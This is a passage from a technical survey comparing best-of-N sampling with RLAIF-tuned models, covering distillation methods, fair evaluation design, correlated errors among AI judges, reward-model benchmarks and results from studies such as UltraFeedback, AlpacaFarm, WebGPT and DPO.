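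**BOND**, from Google DeepMind, combines two measures of the distance between the model and best-of-N. One penalises the model for giving too little probability to the winners, as fine-tuning on winners does. The other penalises it for writing answers that best-of-N would rarely return. The researchers also repeat the process, since best-of-2 applied to a model that already imitates best-of-2 equals best-of-4. If every round worked perfectly, 16 rounds would match best-of-65,536, more than the 60,000 samples that are impractical to draw directly.

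The practical version of the method needs three answers per prompt, one from the model being trained and two from a copy that is gradually updated toward it. The model learns to imitate the better of the copy's two answers and receives a penalty if its own answer scores below both. On Gemma 7B, this method achieved a higher reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at any of four KL penalty strengths.

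Variational best-of-N, from Amini and colleagues, uses only the second of BOND's two distances and minimises it with PPO. The reward is based on an answer's estimated quantile, found by comparing its score with those of a few hundred samples from the reference model. The researchers tested the method on a small model that wrote positive film reviews. They varied the settings of four training methods and looked for the results that no other run beat on both win rate and KL divergence. Half of these came from variational best-of-N, 42% from DPO, and 4% each from PPO and BoNBoN. Best-of-N sampling itself did better than all four.

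BoNBoN, a method from Gui and colleagues, trains a model on both the best and the worst of N answers. In theory, if a model imitated best-of-N perfectly, the logarithm of the ratio of the best answer's probability to the worst's would be higher than in the reference model, by an average of 8.33 for N = 5. BoNBoN trains towards this average increase and also fine-tunes on the best answers, which stops the model from raising the ratio simply by making both answers less likely. With N = 8, on dialogue and summarisation, it achieved high win rates with little change in length, while DPO and a related method nearly doubled the average length to reach similar win rates.

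These results don't settle which method is best. BoNBoN did well in experiments by Gui and colleagues, who invented it, and poorly in a comparison by Amini and colleagues, who were testing a new method of their own. Gui and colleagues also used the same reward model to label the training data and to judge the results, so errors in that reward model would not show up in their win rates.

*Faster WIND* (2024) shows that repeating best-of-N distillation indefinitely leads towards the equilibrium of a game in which two models compete for the higher win rate, and offers a more efficient way to reach it. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists an improved version of BOND among the methods used in the models' reinforcement learning phase.

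Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, train a model directly towards the tilted distribution. The usual obstacle is Z(x), the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. They calculate that a usable estimate of Z(x) would take about 10⁴⁰ samples if scores are normally distributed and β = 0.1. Replacing each score with its quantile makes Z(x) equal to β(exp(1/β) − 1) for every prompt, so each training answer has a known target. The simplest form of the method aims at the distribution that Gui and colleagues proved optimal for win rate. On LeetCode programming problems, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO.

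### Training a model to be sampled from

Training can improve a model's single answers while making it a worse source of candidates for best-of-N sampling. Bagirov and colleagues trained a coding model using the fraction of tests passed as the reward. The model did better on single attempts, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. Training had made its answers more confident and less varied, and it almost never wrote some correct programs that the original model had written occasionally.

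One training method rewards the model for the highest score in a group of samples instead of the average score. The user sees only the highest-scoring of the N samples, so only one has to be good, and the model can try different kinds of answer. This method raised the expected best score by up to 3.7 percentage points over other training methods. The survey *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes the general approach as training a generator for use with best-of-N.

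### When distillation is itself tuning on AI feedback

All these methods work the same way whether the scores come from people, tests or an AI model. Developers who fine-tune the generator on winners picked by an AI model are tuning it on AI feedback. Plain fine-tuning on winners does not use reinforcement learning in the narrow sense, but BOND and variational best-of-N do, so they are forms of RLAIF when an AI model supplies the scores. The difference between best-of-N and an RLAIF-tuned model is then whether selection happens after the user asks a question or during training.

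A model's label may not reveal that it was trained to imitate best-of-N. Google DeepMind tuned the released Gemma 1.1 models this way, using BOND, so anyone who runs best-of-5 on one of them is selecting from outputs that earlier selection has already shaped. If a model imitated best-of-5 perfectly, running best-of-5 on it would be equivalent to running best-of-25 on the original model. By the selector's scores, the winner would beat a single answer from the original model 96.2% of the time, but a single answer from the tuned model only 83.3% of the time.

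## How can best-of-N measure generators and reward models fairly?

A fair comparison of best-of-5 with RLAIF tuning needs to test an untuned and a tuned generator on the same prompts, each with a single sample and with best-of-5. If a study reports only best-of-5 from the untuned generator and single samples from the tuned one, readers can tell which did better, but not how much of the result comes from the tuning and how much from the selector.

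### The four cells

| Cells compared | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Untuned, one sample, and tuned, one sample | Tuning alone |
| Untuned, one sample, and untuned, best-of-5 | Selection alone |
| Untuned, best-of-5, and tuned, one sample | Whether selection can take the place of tuning |
| Tuned, one sample, and tuned, best-of-5 | What selection adds after tuning |
| Untuned, one sample, and tuned, best-of-5 | Both together |

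Suppose we could measure the true quality of every answer. The untuned generator's answers follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The tuned generator's mean is 1, but its standard deviation is only 0.5, because tuning often makes a model's answers more alike. The cells then have these average qualities:

| Cell | Perfect selector | Selector with a correlation of 0.6 |
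|---|---|---|
| Untuned, one sample | 0 | 0 |
| Untuned, best-of-5 | 1.16 | 0.70 |
| Tuned, one sample | 1 | 1 |
| Tuned, best-of-5 | 1.58 | 1.20 |

With a perfect selector, untuned best-of-5 beats a single tuned answer. Selection adds 1.16 to the untuned generator but only 0.58 to the tuned one, because the gain is proportional to the spread of the answers. Tuning alone adds 1, so tuning and selection together add 1.58, less than the 2.16 total of their separate gains.

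The weaker selector's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the quality of the untuned answers. When it picks from five untuned answers, the result is worse than a single tuned sample. Matching the tuned sample would take a correlation of 0.86, or 13 samples instead of five. The weaker selector also helps less on the tuned generator. If its errors stay the same size while the answers get closer together in quality, its correlation drops to 0.35, and selection adds only 0.20.

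A loss for untuned best-of-5 may only mean that the selector was poor. When answers can be checked, researchers can test this by adding a perfect selector to the comparison. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. With up to 128 samples per problem, a selector that knew the right answers reached 98.3%, while two ready-made reward models reached 84.2% and 85.7%. The generator had written a correct solution to almost every problem, but the reward models often selected a wrong one.

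### Why the selector should not also be the judge

The highest of five noisy scores usually overstates the quality of the response it belongs to. Suppose each score is the response's quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the highest of five averages 1.64. Half of the variance in scores is error, so the average quality of the selected response is 0.82.

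If the selector also serves as the judge, untuned best-of-5 scores 1.64. A single tuned answer scores 1, because it wasn't chosen for its score and the judge's errors average out. Best-of-5 therefore appears to win by 0.64 when it actually loses by 0.18. The error is even larger for tuned best-of-5, where selection seems to add 1.30, five times the true gain of 0.26.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a limit on this overstatement. If the errors have variance v and extreme ones are no more common than under a normal curve, the winner of K candidates scores above its true quality by at most

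√(2v · log K)

on average, apart from any constant error that affects every answer to the prompt equally. For five candidates and v = 1 the limit is 1.79, well above the 0.82 in the example. It keeps rising with K, so a larger search needs a separate judge even more.

A second judge whose errors are independent of the selector's would give the right answer, 0.82, on average. Nakano and colleagues tried to approximate this by training a validation reward model on a separate part of their comparison data and using it to score the winners. Its scores predicted human preferences well up to best-of-64. They expected it to overrate the winners at larger N, because answers that exploit one reward model's errors will eventually exploit another's.

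Two AI scorers often share errors. Suppose the selector and the new judge share half of the error variance in the example. The new judge then gives the winner 1.23 on average instead of 1.64, which removes only half of the overstatement and still puts untuned best-of-5 ahead of the single tuned answer.

Evidence suggests that such overlap is common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one language model's answers to grade those of others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it has made the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and decision models, a different kind of automatic judge.

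Reward models also slightly favoured answers from the model they were built on, or from its relatives, when *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) had them score eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. This bias matters little when a reward model chooses among five answers from one generator, but it can skew a comparison between two generators.

Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.67 independent ones, and adding more judges can never reduce it more than averaging two independent ones would. Agreement among the judges doesn't show that they are right. If they all overrate confident answers by one point, their scores are the same as if confident answers really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores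 alone therefore can't reveal a shared error. Checking for contradictions can expose some mistakes, since a model that asserts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this check can't detect a shared error that is internally consistent.

Researchers therefore need some outside evidence, such as human ratings of a sample of answers or tests of whether a program runs. Afrin and Shihab recommend using two outside measures that work in different ways. If researchers estimate each judge's error by subtracting a single outside measure from its scores, any noise in that measure enters all the estimates and looks like an error that the judges share. With two measures whose errors are independent, researchers can separate this noise from the errors that the judges do share.

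In a study of RLAIF, the judge should also differ from the AI model that supplied the feedback for tuning. The generator was tuned to write what that model rates highly, so the model is likely to overrate the generator's outputs, much as a selector overrates the sample it picks.

### What else has to match

Temperature can change which model scores higher even without best-of-N selection. Song and colleagues compared greedy decoding (temperature 0) with sampling at temperature 1. They averaged the sampled scores over 16 runs on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of open-ended requests, and over 128 runs on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

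| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, greedy | Qwen2-7B, sampled | Llama-3-8B, greedy | Llama-3-8B, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 23.7 | 16.1 | 23.5 | 18.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2 | 19.1 | 26.8 | 29.2 |
| GSM8K | 83.5 | 72.0 | 67.6 | 64.4 |
| HumanEval | 67.7 | 48.2 | 58.5 | 31.8 |

On Arena-Hard, Qwen2-7B scored very slightly higher than Llama-3-8B with greedy decoding, but Llama-3-8B led by more than two points with sampling. Across all the models in the study, greedy and sampled rankings agreed least on GSM8K, with a Kendall's τ of 0.71 (1 means identical rankings). Sampling usually lowered scores, but it tended to raise them on AlpacaEval 2. The researchers suggest this is because its requests are simpler and are more often for information than for code.

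These differences also affect how large the benefit of selection looks. On HumanEval, the two reward models raised Llama-3-8B's score to 62.2% and 60.4% with up to 128 samples. Those scores are nearly double the sampled average of 31.8%, but only a few points above the 58.5% the model gets with one greedy answer. A study should report both baselines. The sampled average is the right one for measuring what the selector contributes, because it comes from the same distribution as the candidates, while the greedy score is closer to what a user would get without best-of-N.

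Using the same temperature for both generators doesn't guarantee equally varied responses. Song and colleagues also tested versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct further tuned on preferences with DPO and five other methods, and on several benchmarks the tuned versions' scores varied less from run to run. The best temperature for best-of-5 may therefore be higher for a tuned generator than for an untuned one. One fair procedure is to choose each generator's temperature on prompts kept separate from the test prompts and report the choice.

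The generators should receive the same instructions and worked examples, if any. A purely pretrained model may need examples to produce an answer at all, but giving them only to that model would mix the effect of the examples with that of selection. Researchers should also account for answer length, because language-model judges often rate longer answers higher. AlpacaEval 2 reports a length-adjusted win rate, and researchers using other judges can compare answers of similar length.

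Best-of-5 also uses more computation per question than a single answer, and sometimes more information. OpenAI suggests that WebGPT's best-of-64 may have outperformed reinforcement learning partly because it could visit many more websites. Each attempt could find different facts, so the reward model had more than different wordings to choose from. Studies should therefore report the number of samples, the tokens generated and the computation used for scoring alongside answer quality.

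The uncertainty of a result depends mainly on the number of prompts. Sixteen answers to one question are not sixteen independent tests, because an easy question makes all of them look good. With 500 prompts and one comparison on each, a win rate of 55% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 59%. With 200 prompts and the same win rate, the interval would include 50%. When each prompt has several answers, a suitable method is to resample whole prompts, keeping all the answers to a prompt together, and recalculate the result each time. Landesberg (2026) did this 1,000 times in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*.

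Sampling also adds noise to scores on small benchmarks. In Song and colleagues' study, the best of Qwen2-7B's 128 runs on HumanEval scored 27.4 points higher than the worst. An evaluator who ran the benchmark only once could have reported either score.

### Getting best-of-5 from a larger pool

Nakano and colleagues measured best-of-N by drawing more than N answers to each question and averaging the winner's result over every possible group of N. This wastes fewer answers than repeatedly drawing N new ones and judging only the winner, which for best-of-5 ignores four answers out of five.

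Suppose the pool has M answers, and the selector ranks them from 1 (worst) to M (best). The answer at rank i wins a group of five only if the other four members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. There are C(i−1, 4) ways to choose those four, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and C(M, 5) possible groups in total. The answer's weight is therefore

wᵢ = C(i−1, 4) / C(M, 5)

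and the estimate for best-of-5 is the sum of wᵢ times the judge's score for answer i. With M = 16, there are 4,368 possible groups.

| Rank in a pool of 16 | Groups it wins | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (best) | 1,365 | 31.3% |
| 15 | 1,001 | 22.9% |
| 14 | 715 | 16.4% |
| 13 | 495 | 11.3% |
| 12 | 330 | 7.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 462 | 10.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 0% |

The top answer's weight is 5/16, because it wins every group that includes it and a random group of five includes it 5/16 of the time. The bottom four can never win, since each has fewer than four answers below it.

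A single pool of 16 answers is enough to calculate the baseline, the selector's actual result and the best result possible with five samples. Suppose that four of the answers are correct, and the selector ranks them 16th, 13th, 9th and 3rd from the bottom. A single sample is correct 25% of the time. Their weights (31.3%, 11.3%, 1.6% and 0) add up to 44% for best-of-5. A perfect selector would fail only if all five answers came from the 12 wrong ones, which happens in 792 of the 4,368 possible groups, so it would succeed 82% of the time.

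The estimate is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the result of drawing five fresh answers. It is also steadier than splitting the sixteen answers into three separate groups of five. The judge's random errors average out about as well as they would over five equally weighted winners, although the judge has to score twelve answers instead of three. The same pool also gives best-of-2, best-of-8 or any other size up to 16, by changing the 4 and the 5 in the formula. At best-of-16, all the weight falls on one answer, so the estimate for that prompt is no better than a single trial.

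*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) applies the same weights to estimate how often the top-ranked of k samples is correct. If the selector breaks ties at random, answers with the same score should share their combined weight equally. For calculating uncertainty, the pool still counts as one prompt, however many groups it contains.

### Testing the selector

To compare reward models instead of generators, researchers keep the candidates and the judge fixed and change only the selector. The natural scale runs from picking at random to picking perfectly. Landesberg calls a selector's position on this scale its recovery:

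recovery = (quality of its picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of perfect picks − quality of random picks)

A reward model can agree well with human judgements overall and still have low recovery. Some prompts are easy and get good answers from every model, while others get bad ones. A reward model that detects this difference will score good answers above bad ones across a whole dataset, even if it cannot identify the best of five answers to a single prompt. Best-of-N chooses among answers to the same prompt, so only the correlation within prompts helps it.

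Landesberg measured both correlations on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate answers from closely related models and a stored reference score for each answer. GPT-5, grading from 0 to 100, had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Its recovery was 21%. A smaller test with five other judges, on 500 of the prompts, gave the following results:

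| Selector | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

In the normal model of the four-cell example, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, and these figures come close to that. The assumed correlation of 0.6 would rank above four of the five selectors and below GPT-5.2. However, the reference scores are imperfect measures of quality, and most of the candidates came from different models or instructions. A pilot with several draws from one model was closer to ordinary best-of-N. Its recovery was only 2.2%, but it had just 24 prompts.

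GPT-5 had difficulty partly because it used only about 20 different grades, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Asking it to compare two answers directly raised recovery from 21% to 61% on a set of matched pairs. But direct comparison did worse than separate grades in a stricter best-of-4 test that used a full set of comparisons and counted the tokens used.

Including obviously bad answers also makes a selector look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each set of candidates, GPT-5's recovery rose from 21% to 67%, although it was no better at choosing among the reasonable answers. A useful test needs candidates about as similar to each other as those the selector will choose from in practice.

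### Benchmarks for reward models

Running best-of-N for every new reward model takes a lot of compute, so researchers have built fixed sets of answers with known winners. Early versions used pairs of answers, and the reward model passed if it scored the better one higher. The best known is RewardBench, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results when used for RLHF.

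*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adds a best-of-N test to the usual pairwise comparisons. It uses more than 3,000 prompts, mostly from real conversations, covering 37 kinds of helpfulness task and 12 kinds of harmful request. GPT-4 graded answers from 14 language models. Each best-of-N item has one winning answer and two to five losing ones, and a reward model passes only if it ranks the winner above every loser.

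Picking the best of several answers is much harder than choosing between two. GPT-4o, which had the highest overall score, got 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs right but only 63.9% of the best-of-N items. If errors on different losers were independent, a model that got 81.5% of pairs right would rank the winner above just two losers only 66% of the time. GPT-4o's first place calls for some caution because a closely related model supplied the labels. Human annotators agreed with those labels on about three-quarters of pairs.

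Zhou and colleagues also found that the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings of the ten best reward models were negatively correlated (−0.57), so the best one for either task may be a bad choice for the other.

RMB tested whether its rankings predict practical performance by running best-of-5 sampling at temperature 1 with different reward models and scoring the selected responses on separate benchmarks. Its rankings correlated positively with the results, and its best-of-N items generally predicted them better than its pairwise items did. RewardBench's rankings correlated poorly with the same results. The test did not cover prompted language models such as GPT-4o, or reinforcement learning.

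RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five of them, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% it would score on pairs. The sixth area contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them. The leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

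Malik and colleagues then used 113 reward models to pick from the same 16 answers to each question on seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. This is strong evidence that the benchmark can distinguish good selectors from bad ones, but the reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. It is weaker evidence about whether a two-point lead reflects a real difference. All the answers came from a single generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which was trained on examples but not on preferences. They had tried stronger generators, but so many of those models' answers were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference.

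The benchmark was a much weaker guide to training. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to tune the same generator with PPO. Three of them show the problem:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on the generator itself | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on the generator itself, weaker version | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

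The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so scores can only be compared meaningfully within a column. The first reward model was the best of the 17 at selecting responses, but training with it barely improved on the generator's starting score of 54.1. The third was much worse at selection but far better for training. Malik and colleagues found that PPO worked best when the reward model came from the same model family as the generator and had trained on similar prompts. Since using the same reward model for both methods can favour selection over training, researchers running a four-cell study could give each method the reward model that suits it, or test both methods with several reward models.

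Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested in *reWordBench* whether reward models score answers by their content or by surface features. They altered RewardBench's prompts and answers in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them, adding typos or putting spaces around punctuation. In RewardBench's mathematics items, correct answers always present the result in one format and wrong answers in another. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

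They then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. It was less accurate than an ordinary reward model in all four categories of the original RewardBench, by 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points, but more accurate in three of the four on the altered version. To find out which benchmark was the better guide, Wu and colleagues had each reward model select from 64 samples, and also fine-tuned the generator on the answers each selected. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had no part in the selection, judged the results. It consistently preferred the outputs from the paraphrase-trained reward model, in up to 59% of comparisons. The preference held when the researchers controlled for length, so the original benchmark had ranked the two reward models in the wrong order.

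The outputs beat those of the starting model in about 60% to 80% of comparisons when scored by this separate judge. Best-of-64 would have won 98.5% of comparisons by the selector's own scores.

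## How do untuned models with best-of-N compare with RLAIF-tuned models?

In a direct test with AI feedback, a model without preference training did about as well as its RLAIF-tuned version when given two attempts at each prompt, and clearly better when given sixteen. In other experiments, mostly with human feedback, the two methods performed similarly, and which one did better varied. None of these studies reports a result for five samples, so the best-of-5 figures given here are estimates.

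### One generator and one reward model, used both ways

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) directly compared best-of-N sampling with RLAIF tuning. They took about 64,000 instructions, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to rate every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They then trained a reward model, UltraRM, on these ratings and some human preference data.

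The generator was UltraLM-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on example conversations but not on preferences. For best-of-N, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt and used UltraRM to pick the best of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. For the tuned version, they trained the generator with PPO on UltraRM's scores, for 80 rounds of 512 answers each. GPT-4 then compared each system's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

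| System | Win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| Untuned, one sample | 76.5% |
| Untuned, best-of-2 | 84.6% |
| Untuned, best-of-16 | 91.5% |
| PPO-tuned, one sample | 86.3% |

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each of these win rates has a standard error of 1 to 1.5 points. The 1.7-point gap between best-of-2 and the tuned model could be due to chance, but best-of-16 leads the tuned model by 5.2 points, which is too large a gap for chance to explain.

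The nearest stated win rates to N = 5 are for N = 2 and N = 16. If the win rate rises linearly with the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution, best-of-5 falls about halfway between them, at 88%. Interpolating on the logarithm of N gives almost the same figure. Best-of-5 would then be about two points ahead of the tuned model, a difference too small to confirm with 805 prompts. The safest reading is that, on this benchmark, choosing from five samples with a good reward model worked about as well as tuning on that reward model.

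### How far to trust the result

Cui and colleagues sampled the best-of-N candidates at temperature 1 but ran the tuned model at 0.7. The untuned model scored four points lower at temperature 1 than the 80.7% in their main results, which comes from the public AlpacaEval leaderboard. Best-of-N therefore started from a lower base, although the higher temperature also gave UltraRM more varied answers to choose from. Measured from 80.7%, tuning added 5.6 points, best-of-2 added 3.9 and best-of-16 added 10.8.

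The choice of benchmark may have helped selection more. The researchers tested the tuned model on two other sets of prompts, where the opponent was the stronger gpt-3.5-turbo, but ran best-of-N only on AlpacaEval. With ties counted as half, tuning made the following difference:

| Benchmark | Untuned | PPO-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 80.7% | 86.3% | 5.6 |
| Evol-Instruct | 47.3% | 62.9% | 15.6 |
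| UltraChat | 55.6% | 72.7% | 17.1 |

Tuning produced its smallest gain on the only benchmark where both methods were tested. This is partly because the opponent there was weak, and a model that already wins 80% of comparisons has little room to improve. The choice of training prompts is probably another reason. The PPO training prompts included 10,000 instructions from each of the sources behind the other two benchmarks, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, so the tuned model had trained on similar requests. UltraRM had also learned from answers to those prompts, so best-of-N selection might have gained more on these benchmarks too. Best-of-N was not run on them, so it is unknown which method would have won.

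Another concern is that GPT-4 both rated the answers in the training data and judged the final outputs, so some of the measured improvement may be a better fit to GPT-4's preferences. The researchers had people check a sample of the tuned model's comparisons. On the AlpacaEval prompts in that sample, people preferred the tuned model to text-davinci-003 78.5% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 83.9% of the time. The researchers did not run the same check on the best-of-N answers.

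The experiment also doesn't test AI feedback alone, because UltraRM learned from more than GPT-4's ratings. A version trained only on those ratings agreed with human choices 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 71.0% for the full UltraRM. Without the other data, both methods would have had a weaker reward model.

PPO raised the model's average score on a set of question-answering and multiple-choice tests only from 63.3% to 64.3%, so tuning had made its answers much more popular without teaching it much. This helps to explain why selection did so well. If the tuned model mostly gives answers that the untuned model could already give, sampling a few times from the untuned model has a good chance of finding one.

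### A slight lead for tuning in AlpacaFarm

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared PPO with best-of-N and found PPO slightly better. The researchers wanted to know whether AI judges could replace people in research on preference learning, so they ran the comparison once with simulated preferences and once with crowdworkers' preferences. The simulated judges, 13 combinations of language models and prompts, agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). During training, the researchers reversed a quarter of the simulated labels at random to imitate the inconsistency of human choices.

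The generator without RLAIF tuning was LLaMA 7B, a small pretrained model from Meta, fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. Its answers were again compared with those of text-davinci-003, on 805 instructions.

| System | Simulated feedback and judges | Human feedback and judges |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, pretrained only | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| Fine-tuned on examples, one sample | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuned on examples, best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
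| Trained further on best-of-N winners | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| PPO-tuned, one sample | 46.8% | 55.1% |

The simulated column corresponds to RLAIF. PPO leads best-of-1024 by 1.8 points in that column and by 4.4 points in the human column. Each difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the first is negligible and the second is suggestive at best. The number of samples used in the human comparison is also uncertain, because the main results list the 51% figure under best-of-1024 and a later table lists it under best-of-16.

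Training a model on the responses that best-of-N selected gave only part of the benefit of best-of-N sampling. Gui and colleagues and Amini and colleagues also got poor results from this simple form of distillation.

Both methods also made the answers much longer. The untuned model's answers averaged 278 characters, best-of-16 answers were about twice as long, and PPO answers were slightly longer still. The crowdworkers and the simulated judges both tended to prefer longer answers, so length may account for part of each method's gain.

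Another experiment from the project casts doubt on the ranking in *UltraFeedback*. The researchers used a single GPT-4 prompt, instead of the 13 noisy judges, to label the training data and judge the results. Best-of-1024 then looked much better than PPO, in strong disagreement with the human results. Win rates with human feedback rose and then fell as the methods pushed the reward higher, but with the single GPT-4 prompt they never fell. The researchers think this is because people's choices vary a good deal, which makes the reward model worse, while GPT-4's choices hardly vary.

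Cui and colleagues also used GPT-4 both to label training data and to judge the results, so human judges might have put PPO closer to best-of-16 or even ahead of it. But the parallel is loose, because UltraRM learned partly from human choices and a search over 16 answers puts far less pressure on a reward model than one over 1,024.

*AlpacaFarm* also had people judge models trained only on AI feedback, which few studies do. The model trained with PPO on the noisy simulated labels won 43% of comparisons, no better than the untuned generator's 44%. PPO on the more consistent labels from a single GPT-4 prompt won 50%. The noisy labels had been more useful for predicting how methods would rank with human feedback, but the consistent ones trained a better model. Best-of-N with the untuned generator and a reward model trained on human choices won 51%, about the same as the better RLAIF model. The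 two systems used different feedback, so this is not a clean test of the methods, but it is one of the few cases where people judged both kinds of system against the same opponent.

### Two comparisons with human feedback

The earliest of these comparisons, in WebGPT, favoured best-of-N. Nakano and colleagues started with a 175-billion-parameter model trained by imitation to use a browser. People preferred its best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time. When the model was tuned with reinforcement learning on the same reward model, people preferred its single answers to the original model's 58% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, these figures imply that best-of-64 would have beaten the tuned model in about 61% of direct comparisons.

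Besides the advantage of visiting more websites, the researchers suggested two reasons that apply more widely. The reward model had trained mainly on answers from the imitation model and from best-of-N, so it may have been less reliable on the new kinds of answer that reinforcement learning produced. Reinforcement learning also has many settings to get right, while best-of-N has almost none, so a poor result for tuning may reflect a poor training run. The starting model's performance can also depend on its settings. Nakano and colleagues found that choosing the imitation model's training length and temperature more carefully closed much of the gap that had first appeared between it and the tuned model.

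*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, used best-of-N as a strong baseline and found tuning at least as good. For single-turn dialogue, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the answers that people had preferred in Anthropic's data, then compared DPO with the best of 128 samples from the fine-tuned model. GPT-4 judged both against the preferred answers in the dataset. At each method's best temperature, DPO matched or beat best-of-128. On summaries of Reddit posts, DPO beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. DPO's best result was also higher than that of best-of-N.

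The researchers tried N = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 128, and quality stopped improving at roughly 64 to 128 samples, so this was a fair test of what selection could do with that generator and reward model. They also used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO on the dialogue task, because the one publicly available PPO model they tried did no better than the pretrained model. That substitution is risky because WebGPT and *AlpacaFarm* both found gaps between selection and reinforcement learning, in opposite directions.

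DPO needs no separate reward model, whereas a poor reward model would have limited best-of-N. This gave DPO an advantage here that is separate from any difference between selection and training.

All four studies used models that are weak by the standards of late 2026. Stronger models give good answers more often on a single attempt, which leaves less for either best-of-N or RLAIF to improve.

### How strong is the untuned model?

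All the untuned generators so far had learned from examples, and this makes a large difference. In *AlpacaFarm*, people preferred the purely pretrained LLaMA 7B to text-davinci-003 only 6.5% of the time. Suppose that a perfect selector could foresee the judge's verdict, and that the model had the same 6.5% chance of winning on every prompt. Best-of-5 would then win

1 − (1 − 0.065)⁵ = 28.5%

of the time. That is the best case, since unequal chances across prompts would lower the figure. It is still well short of the 44.3% that the same model achieved with a single answer after fine-tuning on examples, and about half of PPO's 55.1%. By the simulated judges' figures, the same calculation gives 45%, just below PPO's 46.8%. For this model, five samples could not have replaced fine-tuning and preference tuning together, however good the selector.

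The quality of the fine-tuning examples also matters. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, suspected that AI feedback often looks effective because the feedback comes from a stronger model than the examples. A typical project fine-tuned a model on GPT-3.5 answers, then tuned it on preferences from GPT-4. Any improvement might come from preference learning or simply from using GPT-4.

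To separate the two, they used the same set of prompts in three ways, with several pretrained models:

1. They fine-tuned the model on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
2. They fine-tuned it on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then used DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%.
3. They fine-tuned it on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, with no preference training.

Compared with the first method, AI feedback raised the AlpacaEval win rate by more than ten points for most of the models. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers matched or beat AI feedback for every model. When the researchers fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers first, adding GPT-4's feedback brought little or no further gain. They found the same pattern with Claude in place of GPT-4.

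The set-up should have favoured AI feedback, because GPT-4 both gave the feedback and judged the results. Yet GPT-4 rated a model tuned on its feedback no higher than one trained to imitate its answers. This makes the finding more convincing than it would be if the bias had favoured imitation.

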